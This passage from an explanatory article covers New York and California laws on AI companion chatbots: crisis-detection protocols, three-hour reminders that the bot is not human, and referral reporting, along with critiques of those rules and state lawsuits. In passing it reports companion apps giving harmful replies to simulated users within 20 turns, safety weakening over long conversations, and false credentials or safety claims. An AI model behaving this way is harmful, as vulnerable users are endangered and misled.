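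Because so many flags would be false, it makes sense for chatbots to respond gently and often, but to involve other people rarely. A kind question or a helpline number does little harm if the detector is wrong. Contacting a parent or the police should require stronger evidence and, where possible, a human decision.

### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

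California's Senate Bill 243 followed in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish its details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing interaction that it is not human, and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

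Both laws could apply to products that aren't marketed as companions. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's includes systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant with memory might meet some or all of these conditions. Anthropic's published protocol covers much of what California requires, although it doesn't mention the law.

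The three-hour rule is a weak answer to the problems researchers have measured. Adam Raine's parents say he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, but he could have spread that time over many sessions, none of them long enough for a reminder. The simulated users in MIRROR-Eval drew harmful replies from companion apps within 20 turns. The rule also leaves open what counts as a continuing interaction. If opening a new chat restarts the clock, a teenager could talk to a chatbot all evening without seeing a reminder.

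The number of crisis referrals is also a poor measure of safety. A chatbot would make many referrals if it gave a helpline number in answer to every question about ADHD, and might make fewer if it helped distressed users earlier. The count also doesn't show how many people in danger received no referral, or whether the chatbot gave referrals in the first week but stopped by the tenth week.

The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that California has since passed a law that will require companies to turn off certain data and advertising settings for teenagers, who should not be able to turn them back on by themselves.

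Prominent state lawsuits, such as Pennsylvania's against Character.AI and the eight states' against OpenAI, have relied on other arguments, including false credentials and unfounded safety claims. A state can win such a case without proving that a chatbot became less safe as a conversation got longer. But a company that advertises protection for long conversations may have to show a court the failure rates it used to calculate its percentage improvements.
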